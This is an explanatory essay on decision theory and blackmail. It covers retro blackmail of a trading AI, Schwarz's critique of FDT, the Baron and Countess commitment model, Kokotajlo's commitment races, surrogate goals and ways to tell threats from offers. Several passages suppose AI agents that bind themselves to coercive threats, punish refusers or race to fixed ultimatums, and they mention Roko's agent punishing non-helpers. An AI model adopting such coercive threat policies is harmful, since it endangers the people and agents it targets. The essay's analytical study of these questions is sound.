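*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case in which the demand is much larger relative to the harm. A researcher who is good at predicting AIs has a computer virus that would crash the stock market, costing him and an AI that trades on it $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, it will activate after a day unless the AI pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Refusing is the better policy if he attacks refusers less than two-thirds as often as payers, which doesn't require him to predict very accurately.

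An AI that follows CDT pays once the virus is out. If somebody warned it before the researcher obtained its code, it would rewrite itself to refuse, because he would then read the new code and leave the AI alone. Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" removes this solution. The researcher has a copy of the AI's *original* code. He knows that the AI has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, and he takes this into account.

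The AI reasons that nothing it does now can change the copy. If the researcher concludes from the copy that the AI will pay, he will release the virus, and the AI will be better off paying $100 million than losing $150 million. If he concludes that the AI will refuse, it is safe anyway. So the AI doesn't rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher can work this out from the original code, and he releases the virus. If the AI were certain that he would release it, the AI would even pay $49 million to stop somebody from making it refuse.

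Bob the program had the same problem when he made threats, since rewriting his code in January could not change what Alice had read in December. For the AI, any time after its creation is too late, because the researcher can always go back to the code it started with. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an updateless version of CDT would refuse in the first case but still pay in this one. To refuse in both cases, the AI has to treat its own decision and the one the researcher works out from the copy as the same decision. It would then rewrite itself, expecting the researcher to predict that it would. Before switching it on, its builders could also have made it refuse threats.

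### When the letter has already come

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers somebody who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably, though not infallibly, and the target is sure he will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the target would be insane not to pay. FDT tells him to refuse because refusers are rarely blackmailed, but Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," since the target has already been blackmailed.

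Heighn and omnizoid disagree about this blackmail case in the same way they disagree about the creator who makes only people who will cut off their own legs. In *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, Heighn says the target first makes his choice in the blackmailer's mental model of him, so people who refuse are almost never blackmailed. Omnizoid replies in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that someone already being blackmailed should care only about what his act can get him.

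The two sides can agree on all the numbers. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer targets every payer but only one in two million refusers. Payers lose $1 each and refusers lose 50 cents on average, but a refuser who is targeted loses $999,999 more than he would have by paying. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better as a population, but he thinks a fairer test is how well people do in the situations they face, however they got there. He admits that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* calls the debate an impasse and suggests treating theories like FDT as theories of commitment.

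Refusing after the letter arrives is much like punishing after a refusal. In both cases, an agent accepts a loss because a policy of accepting it would have made other people act differently. So someone who thinks the man with the letter should refuse can't dismiss Roko's agent just by arguing that it has no reason to punish because the past is settled.

Schwarz suggests another way to deter blackmailers: changing what the target wants. If a man is so proud that he would rather ruin himself and his blackmailer than pay her, refusing is rational under CDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's case, his pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to him. A commenter noted that he may only need others to think he is irrational. Ideally, he would seem too proud to pay but secretly be willing to, though this would not fool a predictor who knew him well.

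### The Baron and the Countess

If a target can gain by committing to refuse, a threatener can gain by committing to ignore refusals. *The Blackmail Equation*, a forum post based on a model of Yudkowsky's, imagines that Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and wants money to keep quiet about it. Revealing the affair would be as bad for him as for her:

| Countess | Baron | Countess's result | Baron's result |
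|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Keeps quiet | −10 | +10 |
| Pays | Reveals the affair | −110 | −90 |
| Refuses | Keeps quiet | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | Reveals the affair | −100 | −100 |

The Baron can choose among four plans: always reveal the affair, never reveal it, reveal it only if she pays, or reveal it only if she refuses. For each plan, he works out what she would do if she knew he had adopted it. She would pay only under the last plan, so he adopts that one and gains 10.

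This works because the Countess treats the Baron's plan as a fact she can't influence, while he chooses it by considering how she will respond. The post calls his position a "superior epistemic vantage". They can't both hold this position over each other. If he had to treat *her* policy of refusing whatever he did as a fact, he would not blackmail her. She might also get help from someone who holds this position over the Baron, such as a brother who could commit to shooting him if he blackmails her.

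A commenter asked what stopped the Countess from committing to refuse first. Another replied that whoever commits first wins. Suppose she can't tell whether the Baron has already committed. If she doesn't commit, he will, and she will lose 10. If she commits and he already has, she loses 100. So she should commit if she thinks there is less than a 10% chance that he has. He gains 10 by committing if she hasn't and loses 100 if she has, so he should commit if he thinks there is less than a 1 in 11 chance that she has. If each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed, they both commit, and the affair is exposed.

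The first commenter suggested a more flexible policy, in which the Countess pays only blackmailers who would threaten her even if she was certain to refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way. Without the second condition, the Baron could make himself stubborn to get paid.

### The race to commit

In 2019, Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* described how this contest could go wrong between AIs that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Two such agents are like drivers speeding towards each other. The first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but they crash if both throw out their wheels at the same time.

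Each agent wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, which may mean committing before it has thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that both resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. Suppose they have to divide $100 and the second has no use for more than $50. One rule, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is about $67 for the first and $33 for the second. If each AI has committed to the rule that favours it, each will regard the other as a bully and they will fight.

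People have trouble making commitments this strong, but an AI might only have to change its code to make one. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that the resolution had not really bound him.

In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AIs, gave a similar example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately check what the other has done, so both may do it. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if it clashed with the other's. But each might make its demand unconditional for fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

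Conditional commitments can help when each side can inspect the other's. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that two players in a prisoner's dilemma can each commit to cooperate if the other has made the same commitment, and that neither then gains by backing out. But they have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. An agent that doesn't exist yet has no code to reveal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI.

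The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to make failed threats less harmful without changing who wins. Suppose the Countess gives in to threats against a worthless vase exactly as often as she would to threats to reveal the affair. The Baron will prefer to threaten the vase, because smashing it won't ruin him. He can demand as much as before, but if she refuses, they lose only a vase. Protecting the vase is called a surrogate goal. She may need to adopt it before either of them makes any other commitment, and the Baron might demand more once a refusal harms him less.

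*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post of April 2025, argues that agents needn't hurry to make commitments. In its example, a friendly AI in one branch could simulate a hostile AI in another and discover that it tortures anyone who won't make paperclips. The friendly AI can think about its commitments for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't look at the hostile AI until it has made them. The post says it should commit to a demand close to what others are likely to consider fair. If two agents each claim 51% of a pie, the post's rule for punishing excessive demands leaves each with 47%, which is wasteful but not disastrous.

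The comments discussed "rocks with ultimatums", agents that have fixed their demands and can no longer negotiate. One commenter argued that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one, and that if agents often turned themselves into rocks to get their way, others would learn to suspect every rock and refuse it. The author then found what might be a fatal flaw in the post. An agent could make an exception for rocks that fixed their demands before they could know about the exception, because giving in to such a rock avoids a fight and can't have encouraged it to become one. But if other agents reason this way, rocks get what they want and agents again race to become rocks. The author thought the commenter might still be right, but only if the agent that became a rock could foresee at least some of the reasoning behind the refusal.

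### Does it matter who exists first?

According to Kokotajlo, which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. A target who is alive today therefore doesn't necessarily win the race by deciding to refuse before an absent threatener exists.

When Alice reads Bob's code, she learns that he will burn her cabin if she refuses. Although he has not started running, his policy is already fixed from her point of view, as the Baron's is from the Countess's. Suppose instead that she had firmly decided to refuse before she opened the file, and that Bob is updateless and his prior includes her decision. A policy of burning her cabin would cost him $200 and could never get him her $1,000, so he would not adopt it. Because Alice existed first, she had time to decide before she knew his policy, but this helps her only if she did decide then.

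Bob might work from an earlier prior, under which his target had not yet made up her mind. She would be safer if she had always been someone who refuses threats, because then his policy could not have changed her choice at any earlier time. For example, in retro blackmail, a threatener may judge a man by the letters he wrote at 30. If the man follows CDT, he will see no way for a resolution he makes at 50 to affect what the threatener concludes from those letters.

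Most people are in a better position than Alice was after reading the code. They have no code to read, so they can decide to refuse threats without knowing what any absent agent would do, much as an AI can make itself ignore threats before it looks at the outside world. They also need less resolve than the man with the letter, who has to accept a nearly certain loss of $1,000,000, whereas a person who refuses an imagined threatener only has to go on living as before.

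Even so, his refusal may not affect what the threatener does. If the threatener can't predict him individually, he has to rely on others to refuse, as the few refusers among the blackmailer's 10,000 victims did. Refusing also gives no protection from an agent that would harm refusers even if nobody ever gave in, as with the fine that a predictor would have imposed regardless.

### Harming people and not helping them

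Anyone who plans to refuse threats has to be able to tell them from offers. One man asks for $100 to repair a woman's car, and another asks for $100 not to smash it. In both cases she can pay $100 and have a working car, or keep the money and have a broken one.

The forum post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* says that people distinguish threats from offers by comparing the target's options with a default, usually that the other person does nothing. She faces a threat if paying and refusing are both worse for her than the default, and an offer if paying is better for her than the default. The post questions why the default should matter, since it won't happen once the other person has made his threat or offer. But some default is needed, because without one "not blowing up your car" would count as a charitable gift.

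The post's commenters suggested other baselines. One was what the other person ought to do. Another was what he would do if he thought that she didn't respond to incentives. The baselines disagree about some simple cases:

| Demand | Compared with his doing nothing | Compared with what he ought to do | Compared with what he would do if she ignored incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind man wants $1,000 to save a drowning child | Offer | Threat | Threat |
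| An indifferent man wants $1,000 to save the child | Offer | Threat | Offer |
| A man who loves smashing cars wants $100 to spare hers | Threat | Threat | Offer |

The last baseline is the most useful for deciding whom to refuse. The kind man would save the child anyway, so a woman known for ignoring such demands keeps her $1,000 and the child lives. If she refuses the indifferent man, the child drowns. The man who loves smashing cars is giving what Schelling would call a warning, and if she refuses him, she loses the car. To judge whether anyone has behaved badly, she needs the second baseline instead.

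This way of telling threats from offers gives people a reason to become cruel, so that their threats will count as offers. The commenter who proposed it replied that someone who becomes cruel for this purpose is also responding to the prospect of payment, so the baseline should be what they would have done without that prospect. Another commenter objected that "an agent that doesn't respond to incentives" is not well defined, because the phrase doesn't specify how such an agent makes decisions.

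Another test is whether she wants people to approach her with such demands. Traders who expect her to buy will stock things she wants, while blackmailers who expect her to pay will look for her secrets. The two tests can give different results. According to one commenter, 19th-century railway companies made third-class benches uncomfortable so that people would buy second-class tickets. If passengers had ignored this incentive, the companies would have had no reason to do this, so the benches are a kind of threat. But the passengers would still rather have the railway than not.

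Roko's agent makes a threat by all three baselines in the table, since it would have no reason to punish anyone if people ignored incentives. If it instead gave its helpers long, happy lives and left everyone else as they were, that would be an offer compared with doing nothing. But if the agent is benevolent, it would have given everyone such lives had it not been trying to influence people, so by the last baseline it is threatening to withhold those lives from anyone who does not help.

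The choice of baseline also affects whether Nelson's promise to switch off copies of a rogue AI is a promise to harm them. If the baseline is doing nothing, switching off a running copy harms it, because it would otherwise continue. But the baseline could instead be what Nelson would have done if the AI ignored incentives. Nelson would then have had no reason to run the copy, so switching it off is not a harm, since a copy that runs briefly is no worse off than one that never runs.
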